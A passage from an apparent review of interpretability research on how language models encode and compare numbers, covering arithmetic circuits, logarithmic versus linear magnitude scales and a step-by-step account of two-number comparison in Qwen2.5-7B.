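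Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama-3-8B activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all answers in that range. Other neurons activate when the first number is even. Many neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest, though no single neuron picks it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one rule, though they drew up the list of rules by eye and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped with a rule by more than 60 per cent.

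If a model uses the Clock algorithm, damaging one circle should make answers less precise in the same way for every sum. If it relies on separate rules, removing the neurons for one rule should mainly harm the problems to which that rule applies. Nikankin and colleagues ran this second test on Llama-3-8B. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model did much worse when they removed neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem. They also found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

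These results do not rule out the circles. A neuron that responds to every even number follows a simple rule, but its activity is also a wave with period 2. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 carries the same kind of rough information as a wave with a long period. The disagreement is over whether the neurons compute the sum together or whether each one independently promotes answers that fit its own rule.

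### Evidence from months, weekdays and hours

The best evidence on this point comes from Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B adds the same way for months, weekdays and hours as for ordinary sums. The model represents the months on a circle of twelve, but it doesn't find the month six months after August by going halfway round that circle. It combines the two inputs in the MLP at layer 18, and probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer month at the final position until layers 22 to 25. When Feucht and colleagues copied activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months at layer 18, the model answered February, the fourteenth month counting from January. Copying activity this way produced the month matching the copied sum about as often as the model normally gets such questions right.

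The 28 units they traced the addition to are neurons in this MLP, 0.2 per cent of its total. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, whereas removing all the others in the layer left it at 86 per cent. Individually, the neurons look like heuristics. One with period 10 responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. But each neuron also adds a small arrow in the plane of the circle with the same period. For 18 + 4, the arrows for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 add up to an arrow pointing at the position of 22 on that circle. Removing just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the opposite parity, as the wave account predicts.

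These neurons may also perform part of the missing multiplication. In Llama's MLPs, a neuron's activity is the product of two separately computed factors. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor depended on the starting month, day or hour and the other on the number of steps to add. The angle-addition identities use products of this kind. In ordinary sums, however, both factors depended on both numbers in all 28 neurons, so the neurons only partly match the identities.

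For addition in this model, the neurons seem to compute the sum together, and the simple rules describe parts of that computation. This is weaker evidence about other models, and no comparable account exists for multiplication or division. Even in Llama, Feucht and colleagues had to steer the circles at ten times their normal strength to change the answers, so later layers probably also use other information.

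They also found that the model can add correctly and still give the wrong answer. The model answered wrongly when asked which month comes twenty months after October. Yet when they copied its activity into an ordinary addition problem, the output was often 30, which is 20 + 10. This procedure recovered the right sum for 63 per cent of the month questions the model got wrong. In those cases the error came later, when the model had to turn the sum into a month.

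*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests addition when the model must infer the number of steps. The prompts describe a conference between January 13 and March 13, equate that length of time with the time between May 13 and a missing date, and leave the model to supply the date. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activity that depended jointly on the first two months was arranged by the gap between them, and removing it around layer 15 sharply reduced accuracy. From about layer 18, the model relied instead on activity arranged by the answer. Two other pairs of months formed equally orderly patterns according to the gap between them, but removing those patterns made almost no difference to accuracy.

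### Other shapes, and shapes left over from other quantities

In November 2026, Kumar and colleagues compared the helix with closely related curves and tested whether a helix found for one quantity was left over from another, neither of which Kantamneni and Tegmark had done. They used the same three models on two-digit addition and multiplication, and read the activity at the final "=" sign, at five layers, on problems the model answered correctly. They looked for 108 quantities, including the operands, digits, carries, partial products and simple properties such as parity. Each case was one quantity in one model, task and layer, with the activity prepared in one of three ways. They put the cases through four tests.

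Of 1,620 cases, 89 per cent passed the decodability test without preprocessing the activations. But most pairs of quantities shared directions more than chance would predict.

Kumar and colleagues fitted a line, a circle, a helix, a torus, a ribbon and a circle with drifting radius, with a smooth cubic curve as the baseline. They scored each shape on how closely it fitted, with a penalty for unnecessary flexibility. The ribbon scored best in 1,208 of 1,457 cases, the torus in 230 and the simple helix in two. In 338 cases, the best shape's lead was large and stable enough to identify the exact shape, which was always a ribbon or a torus.

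A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the number. If s is the number v rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and ω is 2π/T, its features are

[ s, cos ωv, sin ωv, s cos ωv, s sin ωv ]

Without the last two features, this is an ordinary helix with a single period. With them, the circle can be wider for large numbers than for small ones, so the code no longer represents size and last digit independently. A torus combines two circles with different periods and has no linear component. It often fits last digits, which repeat as numbers increase.

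This refines the helix account, because a ribbon is a kind of helix. It does not show that the ribbon would fit better than the helix Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed, which has four periods, because the helix in this comparison had only one. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted each operand at its own token. By the "=" sign, the activity has begun to turn towards the answer, which Kumar and colleagues suggest could be why the ribbon fits better there than a circle.

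They also tested whether each shape was owned by its quantity or inherited from related ones. They ran this test only on the 46 of 108 quantities for which they had listed in advance the related quantities that might produce the same shape. For a sum, these are its two operands. They removed the directions of the related quantities and fitted the shapes again. If a shape's advantage over the cubic curve grew, they counted it as owned, and otherwise as inherited. Of 1,330 shapes, 253 (19 per cent) were owned and 1,077 (81 per cent) were inherited. None of the 217 shapes for the answer's digits and the carries was owned.

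A helix that appears in a probe for an answer digit may therefore come from the numbers that went into the calculation. But the test is strict, because a sum's shape counts as inherited if the model represents the sum just by adding the vectors of its two operands. The removal can also delete directions that belong to the quantity itself.

**Causal use.** Kumar and colleagues replaced part of the activity at the "=" sign with its average. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.6 points when they replaced all the directions the probe had found, and by 7.7 points when they replaced only the directions the shape occupies (five at most). The shape's directions therefore accounted for about 61 per cent of the probe's causal effect, ranging from 69 per cent in GPT-J to 42 per cent in Llama. The models also depend on information in the remaining directions, where the shape is absent. Owned shapes affected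 the output in 41 per cent of cases and inherited shapes in 42 per cent, so an inherited shape can still matter to the answer.

Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests. One was the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J, which is 3 + 2 = 5 for 37 + 25. Removing the directions for the separate tens digits made the sum's ribbon stand out more, and averaging out the ribbon's own directions cut accuracy by 35.5 points. The full sum a + b, which is central to the Clock algorithm, never passed all four tests, although only ten of its cases reached the ownership test. The total is small partly because the thresholds are strict, but a clear helix in a probe is still weak evidence that the model computes with that quantity.

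### Sums longer than those in training

A model that has learned a general procedure for addition should be able to add numbers longer than those it was trained on. Barman, Naim and Asher tested this on Llama-3.2-1B in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (October 2026). They trained the model further on 50,000 additions of numbers with up to 15 digits. It then solved 94.4 per cent of new problems of those lengths, but only 0.1 per cent of problems with numbers one or two digits longer.

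They then gave the model sums of numbers up to 999 and used linear probes to read remainders from its activity just before the answer. They repeated this with a second version that received a Fourier-based description of each number alongside its ordinary tokens and was further trained to represent properties such as digit position and carries.

| Quantity read by the probe | Chance | Ordinary training | With number features |
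|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit of a | 10% | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| Last digit of b | 10% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Sum odd or even | 50% | 62.5% | 100.0% |
| Last digit of a + b | 10% | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Last two digits of a + b | 1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

After ordinary training, the model encoded the last digits of both operands but hardly anything about the last digit of their sum. This would be surprising if it had already built a helix for the answer. Tokenisation may partly explain the result. About half of these sums have four digits, and if the tokeniser splits 1450 into 145 and 0, the model can start its answer without the final digit. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the other half fit into a single token.

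The number features made the sum's last digit readable and raised accuracy on numbers one or two digits longer to 26.7 per cent, but accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer was still only 0.1 per cent. To add numbers of any length, the model must therefore line up the digits and pass carries between them, as well as have the right remainders. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, position markers showing each digit's column raised accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer from 0 to 34.2 per cent, while number features raised it to only 10.4 per cent. Barman and colleagues caution that their tests do not fully separate trouble representing long numbers from trouble adding them.

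A model's written steps do not necessarily show how it adds either. Barman and colleagues gave the larger Qwen3-32B a column-by-column procedure and asked it to record every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of those. For 55900 + 40560, its written steps led to 100000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96460.

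## Is size stored on a linear or a logarithmic scale?

On a linear scale, equal differences take up equal space, so the step from 500 to 1,000 is fifty times as long as the step from 10 to 20. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios take up equal space, so both steps are the same length because each doubles the number. The table shows where several numbers fall on both scales, with 1 at position 0 and 1,000 at position 100.

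| Number | Linear position | Logarithmic position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 43.4 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 66.7 |
| 500 | 49.9 | 90.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

If a model set the price of the water filter in proportion to the number's position on a logarithmic scale, the price for protecting 1,000 people would be only three times the price for protecting 10. However, later layers could undo this compression.

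Psychologists have long studied a similar question in people. Weber's law, which dates from 1834, states that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed share of the size of the thing judged:

ΔS / S = k

The constant k is the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can barely tell 100 from 120 or 1,000 from 1,200, and can't tell 1,000 from 1,020. Cacioli gives 0.10 to 0.25 as the human range for numbers.

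A logarithmic scale produces Weber's law if the blur is the same at every position, because the distance between S and S + ΔS is log(1 + ΔS/S), which depends only on the ratio. A linear scale also produces the law if the blur grows in proportion to the number. Behaviour that follows the law is therefore consistent with either scale, and researchers have to examine the activity itself to tell them apart.

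### An apparent disagreement

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured how six open models space numbers internally. They used the numbers from 1 to 20 and narrow bands of numbers around higher powers of ten. Each model saw a few examples of a number copied after an "=" sign and then had to copy a new one. The researchers recorded the model's activity at the last "=" sign, projected it onto a single direction, and measured the gaps between the average positions of the bands. The ratio of each gap to the one before, β, would be 1 on a logarithmic scale and 10 on a linear one.

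| Model | β with PCA | β with partial least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, the spacing in every model is far closer to logarithmic than to linear, and three models compress large numbers even more than a logarithm would. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B means little, because its numbers were barely in order along that direction. Partial least squares gives higher values throughout, and in Mistral it makes the spacing look linear, though with a very wide margin of error. AlQuabeh and colleagues trust PCA more, because partial least squares is fitted to the known numbers and so tends to stretch the spacing to match them.

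*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) is mostly consistent with a logarithmic scale, although Cacioli and others cite it as evidence for a linear one. Zhu and colleagues gave two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B additions with numbers of two to ten digits. They used linear probes to predict log₂(n) rather than n, because the numbers covered such a wide range that a direct regression could go wrong. The probes followed the numbers closely from the first layer on. A weighted sum of the activity therefore gives the logarithm of the number, as one would expect from a logarithmic scale. "Linearly" in the title refers to this weighted sum, not to the spacing of the values.

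Cacioli proposed a different reconciliation, in which linear probes can succeed on a smooth compressed curve because short stretches of it are nearly straight. This holds only for narrow ranges. Between 500 and 1,000, a straight-line function of the logarithm explains more than 99 per cent of the variation in the numbers themselves. From 1 to 1,000 it explains about 75 per cent, and for a mixture of two- to ten-digit numbers like the one Zhu and colleagues used, about 30 per cent. If a model stored size only along a logarithmic direction, a linear probe for the numbers themselves would therefore fit poorly over a wide range.

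However, a model represents numbers in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the distances between them can look logarithmic overall while their positions along one direction still increase linearly with n. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a nearly perfect linear fit in GPT-J, though only for numbers below 100. A direct test would fit one probe to n and another to log n over a wide range, then compare them on held-out numbers.

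### Distances between 26 numbers

Cacioli measured the spacing without a probe. The study placed each of its 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five short sentences, averaged the activity over the sentences, and computed the distance between every pair of averages. It then fitted three formulas to the 325 distances:

linear: d = a + b × |n₁ − n₂|

logarithmic: d = a + b × |log n₁ − log n₂|

power: d = a + b × |n₁^β − n₂^β|

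The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The logarithmic formula fit better than the linear one at all 16 layers in the second half of each network. In Llama's best layers, it explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distance, compared with 14 to 32 per cent for the linear formula. The power formula fit best with an exponent β of about 0.01, and it approaches the logarithmic formula as β approaches zero.

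The pattern also held for durations from one second to one year and for distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. For durations in Llama, the power formula fitted slightly better than the logarithmic one at 9 of the 16 layers. Qwen2.5-7B, which Cacioli added later, showed the same pattern with a looser fit. The base version of Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions, also showed the pattern, so the spacing must come from the original training on text.

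The choice of numbers put the linear formula at a disadvantage, because 19 of the 26 are below 100 and a linear scale that reaches 1,000 places them very close together. Any code that keeps small numbers apart would fit better. Cacioli accepts that other smoothly compressed curves would fit about as well as a logarithm. Distances also stay the same when the whole pattern rotates. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing distances therefore cannot reveal which directions hold the number or whether the model uses those directions.

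*NumerosityVLM* (2026) tested a narrower range, the numbers from 1 to 100, in the language models inside several systems that also process images. In the stronger group, a logarithmic curve explained 95 per cent of the variation along the main direction and a straight line 73 per cent. Neither fitted well in the weaker group, where the logarithmic curve explained an average of 43 per cent and the straight line 34 per cent.

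### Less order in ordinary text

These studies used short, uniform prompts. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) instead used 5,000 passages of web text and labelled each number by its order of magnitude. In two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, the numbers did not form a coherent line. They did not progress clearly from small to large along the main direction, which accounted for only 40 to 62 per cent of the variation between the averages for each order of magnitude. It took four or five directions to account for 90 per cent. Probes could still estimate the order of magnitude in new passages, but they explained only 54 to 69 per cent of its variation.

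The same drop appears within a single model. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained probes on Mistral-7B to predict the logarithm of a number. The typical error was 2.3 per cent in fixed-format prompts and 19 per cent in scientific papers. They suggest that numbers play many more roles in papers, and that the model may represent them along different directions depending on the role. Even in the fixed-format prompts, a probe trained on ordinary decimals did poorly on scientific notation such as 5.7 × 10², and vice versa. A probe trained on both notations did very well on both, so a common direction exists, but a probe trained on only one notation can miss it.

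A request to value a policy is closer to ordinary text than to "The number 20 is a quantity". But an error of 19 per cent is much smaller than a hundredfold difference in the number of people, so the loss of precision would not by itself make 1,000 and 100,000 look alike.

Evidence from single neurons also suggests that size is stored in a more complicated way than on one scale. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters, far larger than Cacioli's, and found neurons that track size closely in all of them. When they ranked neurons by how well a straight line fitted their response, the top ones all rose or fell steadily as numbers grew. When the ranking allowed for a curve, they also found neurons in every model that respond most to numbers in the middle of the range. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models,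 many of these responded in much the same way to "17" and "seventeen", so they do more than detect particular digits. Looking only for steadily rising neurons would therefore reveal a number line but miss these mid-range neurons.

### Whether models use the scale

Cacioli then asked the models to choose the larger of two quantities that were worded differently, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2 per cent when the numbers differed by 5 per cent to 89.2 per cent when one was three times the other. This gives a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the human range, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. Qwen's Weber fraction was 0.18, with an even wider interval than Llama's.

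Llama resembles people less closely than one would expect from its Weber fraction of 0.20. A person with that Weber fraction would almost never confuse two numbers that differ threefold, but Llama chose wrongly with such pairs more than one time in ten. Many of its errors probably came from misreading the wording.

Cacioli attributes Mistral's result to a broken link between its scale and its answers, because Mistral scored only 50 per cent even on plain digits. But the prompt format probably caused that failure, since both models scored above 97 per cent on other digit prompts in the same study, and Mistral scored at least 99.9 per cent in Cacioli's later paper, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*.

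Llama and Mistral scored between 47 and 50 per cent on durations and distances, no better than guessing, although the logarithmic spacing was as clear for these quantities as for plain numbers. This could mean that the models have a scale for size but do not use it, or that they failed to convert units. The questions mixed units, such as 1 year and 200 days, so a model had to convert them before comparing, and the activity grouped quantities by unit more than by size. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not, so the result cannot show which explanation is right.

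Unit conversion is a plausible source of these misjudgements. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda et al., 2026) examines how Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. It reports that two separate cues, one from the numerals and one from the units, predicted the models' preferences better than a comparison on a common scale did.

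To test whether the models use the logarithm of size, Cacioli pushed their activity along the direction that a probe had found for it, and compared the effect with pushes along ten random directions. At layer 5 of Llama, the push changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.1 times as much as the random pushes. At layer 23, where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic, the push had only 1.2 times the effect of the random ones. In Mistral the ratio fell less, from 2.9 at an early layer to 2.3 at the later layer where the spacing was clearest, though the effect at that later layer was tiny.

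Differences between layers could explain this. Zhu and colleagues patched the activity at the number tokens in Mistral-7B while it was adding. Patching before layer 14 changed the answer strongly, but after layer 20 it had little effect, and patching the last token of the prompt changed the answer instead. A clear scale at a late layer may therefore appear only after the model has finished using the activity at the number tokens.

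The steering results have other weaknesses. They come from one independent researcher and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probe had far more weights than there were numbers to fit, so many directions would have fitted equally well, and the experiment tried only one. The later layers could also use size in a way that pushing along a single direction does not affect. However, a straight direction can be enough for some tasks. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares numbers along linear directions even though its representations of them lie on a curve.

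Zhu and colleagues' probe direction for the answer affects Mistral's output in addition problems, but only roughly. When they steered the model along this direction, it gave a larger number in 73 per cent of trials. Any larger number counted as a success, and in one example the answer jumped from 6,455 to 12,515.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model the sum 5678 + 1234 and replaced its activity at one digit of 5678 with the activity from the same place in 9999. When they did this at the last digit, the model gave the answer to 5679 + 1234. A probe could read the whole value, 9999, from the copied activity, but the model used only the final 9. The model seems to use the digits to add, even at a position where the size of the whole number is available.

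### Variation that shrinks as numbers grow

In people and other animals, internal estimates of number become more variable in proportion to the number, a pattern called scalar variability. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, looked for it in the activity from the earlier study, for the two main models and the base version of Llama. For each number, the paper measured how far the activity varied between the five sentences, and fitted

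spread ∝ n^α

α was negative at all 16 later layers in all three models, whereas scalar variability would make it 1. It averaged between −0.03 and −0.05 in the full activity. Along the main direction of size, it was −0.19 in Llama-Instruct, −0.21 in Mistral and −0.09 in the base model. At −0.19, the spread for 1,000 is about a quarter of the spread for 1. The spread also correlated with how often each number occurs in text, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. Cacioli suggests that this is because common numbers, which are mostly small, appear in more kinds of context.

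This is the reverse of the biological pattern, but the contrast depends on the units. Variability that grows in proportion to the number, as in animals, gives the benchmark α of 1 on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, the same variability has a constant width, so the benchmark is 0. If the main direction is logarithmic, an α of −0.19 corresponds to a spread of about n^0.81 on a linear scale, which still grows with size, but more slowly than in animals.

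The measurement also provides little evidence about whether noise causes flat valuations. A model produces the same activity each time it processes the same sentence, so the spread between five fixed sentences comes from context rather than random error.

### Why text might produce a logarithmic scale

Efficient coding is the idea that a system with limited precision should be most precise where precision is most useful. A code with a fixed number of distinguishable positions carries the most information when it uses all of them equally often, so common numbers should get more room than rare ones. If n occurs with frequency proportional to 1/n, the room around n should also shrink as 1/n. The total room from 1 to n then grows as log n.

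Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in half a million web documents. Their frequency fell as n^−0.77, which makes 10 about six times as common as 100. Under the simple argument above, this gives a scale of n^0.23, on which the step from 500 to 1,000 is 2.4 times as long as the step from 10 to 20. The two steps were almost equal in the models, so the models compress large numbers more than the simple argument predicts. Cacioli cites a more general version in which compression is approximately logarithmic when frequency falls with any exponent from 0.5 to 1.5.

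The evidence is also only correlational. The frequencies and the spacing both have roughly the right shape, but none of these studies changed the frequencies and retrained a model. The web documents are a stand-in for the models' own training data. Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because Cacioli found no such scale among 26 nouns matched to the numbers in frequency. The distances between the nouns followed their meanings.

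Karkada and colleagues derive a similar shape from which words occur together, not from how often each one occurs. Wu and colleagues also make an efficient-coding argument, but they use it to describe what would be optimal, which the models follow only in part. Training otherwise identical models on text with different distributions of numbers would test whether frequency matters.

### Length, spelling and the jump from 9 to 10

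The number of digits is a coarse logarithmic scale, since it rises by one each time a number grows tenfold. A model that represented only length would therefore look roughly logarithmic over a wide range. AlQuabeh and colleagues checked for this with random strings of letters matched to the numbers in length. In Pythia and Mistral, the strings were ordered almost as strictly as the numbers, and in Pythia they had nearly the same β, 0.53 against 0.54. But the main direction accounted for only about half as much of the variation for strings as for numbers, so length explains part of the pattern but probably not all of it.

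The number of digits has the most influence early in the network. At the first layer of Llama-2-7B, Zhu and colleagues' probes gave nearly the same value to numbers with the same number of digits, but by layer 10 the probes separated these numbers well. Cacioli compared distances and also attributed much more of the variation to the logarithm of size than to the number of digits.

The number of digits still affects how far apart a model places two numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* tested six models on numbers around 10 and around 100. In every model, the step from 9 to 10 was between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long as the average step nearby, while there was no such jump around 15. Whether two numbers fell on opposite sides of 10 explained a further 5 to 27 per cent of the variation in distance, beyond what the logarithm explained. The effect was several times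 larger at 100. The jump at 10 also appears in Llama, which uses one token each for 9 and 10, so tokens are not the only cause.

The jump affects the output a little. Most of the models were more confident about which of two numbers was larger when one had more digits, even at the same logarithmic distance. In Llama, steering the activity along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers changed this confidence strongly at layer 5 and hardly at all by layer 16, much like steering along the direction of size.

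Spelling also affects how similar models judge two numbers to be. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures. One is essentially 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The other is edit distance, the fewest single-character changes that turn one numeral into the other, so 100 and 200 are one change apart. The ratio measure explained 61 per cent of the variation in the ratings, edit distance 21 per cent, and the two together 73 per cent. Replacing the ratio measure with plain differences lowered the combined figure to 57 per cent. Labelling the numbers as integers or as strings of text moved the ratings towards one measure or the other, but never removed the influence of spelling.

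Ratings are a model's answers to questions, so they are only indirect evidence of how it stores numbers. But Marjieh and colleagues found the same mixture inside Llama-3.1-8B, and it also affected a practical choice. In one example, the models were told that a compound was needed at 785 parts per million and that the available test tubes were at 685 and 791. The right choice is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube with more matching digits in 37 per cent of three-digit cases and 47 per cent of five-digit cases. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 11 and 19 per cent, and GPT-4o almost never made the mistake. These errors are misjudgements of which quantities are close, and they don't explain why a valuation would rise too slowly as the quantity grows.

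## How models decide which of two numbers is larger

To choose between a filter that protects 1,450 people and one that protects 145,000, a model has to compare the two numbers. It can't do this using only the circles with periods up to 100, because they encode remainders rather than size. It needs a feature whose value increases with the number, or a way to compare the numbers digit by digit.

### Early evidence

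People pick the larger of two numbers faster when the numbers are further apart, such as 1 and 9 rather than 1 and 2 (the distance effect). They are also faster with 1 and 2 than with 8 and 9 (the size effect), and generally faster when the ratio between the numbers is larger (the ratio effect). Psychologists explain all three effects with a mental number line on which large numbers lie closer together than small ones.

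*Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (Shah, Marupudi and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same effects in six small, older models, including BERT and GPT-2. The researchers did not have the models compare numbers. They measured how similar the vectors for the numbers 1 to 9 were, and assumed that similar vectors would be harder to tell apart. On average, the expected curves explained 95 per cent of the variation for distance, 79 per cent for ratio and 65 per cent for size. Averaging the similarities before fitting a line inflated the figures for distance and size.

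Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced a comparison through GPT-2 small. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. On average, the model assigned valid end years a total probability 82 percentage points higher than invalid ones. A few attention heads carried the 32 to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in the last four layers raised the scores of later years. No single neuron can do this, because each neuron always raises or lowers the scores of the same years, and only the strength of the effect varies. Together, the ten most important neurons in one MLP produced a rough version of "greater than".

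GPT-2 represented the start years in order, but removing the directions that encoded this order changed the output little, so Hanna and colleagues could not show that the model used it. When the sentence instead gave the end year and asked for the start year, the same parts of the network were active, and GPT-2 wrongly predicted a later year.

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, found causal evidence for a direction of size in larger models. They asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B which of two people was born first, and shifted the activity at the second name along a direction associated with birth years. This flipped the answer clearly more often than a shift in a random direction did. The effect was limited to roughly the first half of the layers, much as Cacioli found when steering along a direction for size. For latitudes, which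 Llama compared little better than chance, the shift had only slightly more effect than a random one. The experiment shows that the direction affects the answer, but not how the model gets from two positions along it to an answer.

### One comparison, step by step

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues filled that gap in September 2026. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, they followed the comparison of two-digit numbers through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. The prompt gave one worked example and then a sentence such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The model completed it correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. For 60 and 10, the steps are:

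1. After layer 13, the activity at the last digit of 60 has a component along one direction, u, that rises with the size of the number. The vectors for different numbers lie on a curve, but this single direction is enough to control the comparison.
2. At the last digit of 10, an attention head in layer 14 attends to the first number, whatever its value. It adds the size of 60 to the residual stream along another direction, v₁.
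3. The size of 10 is already present at that position, along a direction v₂. The two directions are almost at right angles, so the pair becomes a point in a plane, with 60 setting one coordinate and 10 the other.
4. Neurons in the layer-14 MLP each respond to part of this plane. Some detect that the numbers fall in a certain range, and others compare them within a limited range.
5. Neurons in the layer-15 MLP combine these local results into a comparison that works for all two-digit numbers. They write the result along one direction, which has one value if the first number is larger and another if the second is.
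6. Later layers use this result to output the number in the winning position, 60.

The point in step 3 is

x = f₁(60) v₁ + f₂(10) v₂

where f₁ and f₂ are functions that rise with the number. Hindupur and colleagues describe such functions with a logarithmic curve, p log y + q. As in the work of Zhu and colleagues, "linear" refers to the single direction and not to even spacing.

A straight line through the plane would separate the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest. The network builds this boundary from pieces, because each neuron in layer 14 has a gate that confines its response to a region of the plane. As in Llama's MLPs, the gate is one of two factors that are multiplied to give the neuron's activity.

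If researchers copy the relevant activity from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answers 3 rather than 10 or 60. This happens because the copied activity marks the first number as the larger one, and in the final step the model outputs whatever number comes first in its own prompt. In one trial, Hindupur and colleagues copied the component along u from 99 into a prompt with 12 and 61, and the model gave 12 as the maximum, treating the first number as large but still reading its digits correctly.

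### How strong the evidence is

The researchers tested their interventions on 400 pairs that they had not used to find the directions. They scored the interventions by how often the model's answer began with the first digit of the wrong number that this account predicts, such as the 1 of 12 in the example.

| Activity copied from the other run | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
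| Direction u, at the first number | 94.0% | not tested |
| Direction v₁, from the attention head | 46.0% | 0% |
| Direction v₂ | 0% | 79.0% |
| v₁ and v₂, one by one | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| The plane containing v₁ and v₂ | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| All activity after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Answer direction after layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

The plane has two dimensions out of 3,584, yet copying it produced the predicted first digit almost as often as copying everything at that position. When the second number differed, copying the plane produced the whole predicted number in 94.0 per cent of cases. Copying everything did so in only 11.5 per cent, because it usually led to the predicted first digit and then a wrong one. The other scores in the table hardly change when the whole number has to match. Copying v₁ and v₂ one by one does nearly as well as copying the plane, which supports the claim that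 the model simply adds the two sizes. The answer direction does worse in the last column, probably because the researchers fitted it on pairs in which the first number differed.

Twelve of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs, six in each, ranked among the twenty most important regardless of which number differed. Holding these twelve at their old values made copying the plane much less effective.

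Copying the whole vector at the first number, including its component along u, produced the predicted first digit only 7 per cent of the time and the whole predicted number only 0.3 per cent of the time. This result fits the account badly, and other parts of the vector must have counteracted the component along u. The method that found u trains a direction to have the desired effect, so it can find a shortcut that the model does not normally use. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this danger and point to the attention head and the neurons as separate evidence. They also claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, and the model may have other ways of reaching the same result.

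The numbers in these interventions differed by at least 10 and began with different digits. The model also correctly judges 62 to be larger than 61, but the experiments do not show how. A coarse scale might not separate numbers this close, and the model could be comparing their digits instead.

Yuchi and colleagues found signs that models do more than subtract one rough size from another. In their pairs, one number was in scientific notation, which often led the models to answer wrongly. When the two numbers differed by less than about 15 per cent, comparing a probe's estimates of their sizes picked out the larger no better than guessing. A classifier trained on the activity at the end of the question did much better on close pairs in four of seven models. The activity in those four models therefore contains more precise information about which number is larger than the separate estimates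 provide.

### Three numbers

When given three numbers, Qwen computes at each new number whether it is the largest so far. Given 30, 70 and 50, it would compute "yes" at 70 and "no" at 50. At the third number, it adds three directions instead of two, and the MLPs again compare within regions. At the end of the prompt, an attention head in layer 20 attends to the position of the largest number.

It is still unclear how that head finds the right position. Hindupur and colleagues hypothesise that the model goes backwards through the marks and stops at the first "yes", which here would give 70. The causal evidence is also weaker than for two numbers. Interventions at the third number seldom changed the model's answer when the first or second number differed, so the researchers measured how much the scores of the possible answers changed.

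### Comparing counts along a curve

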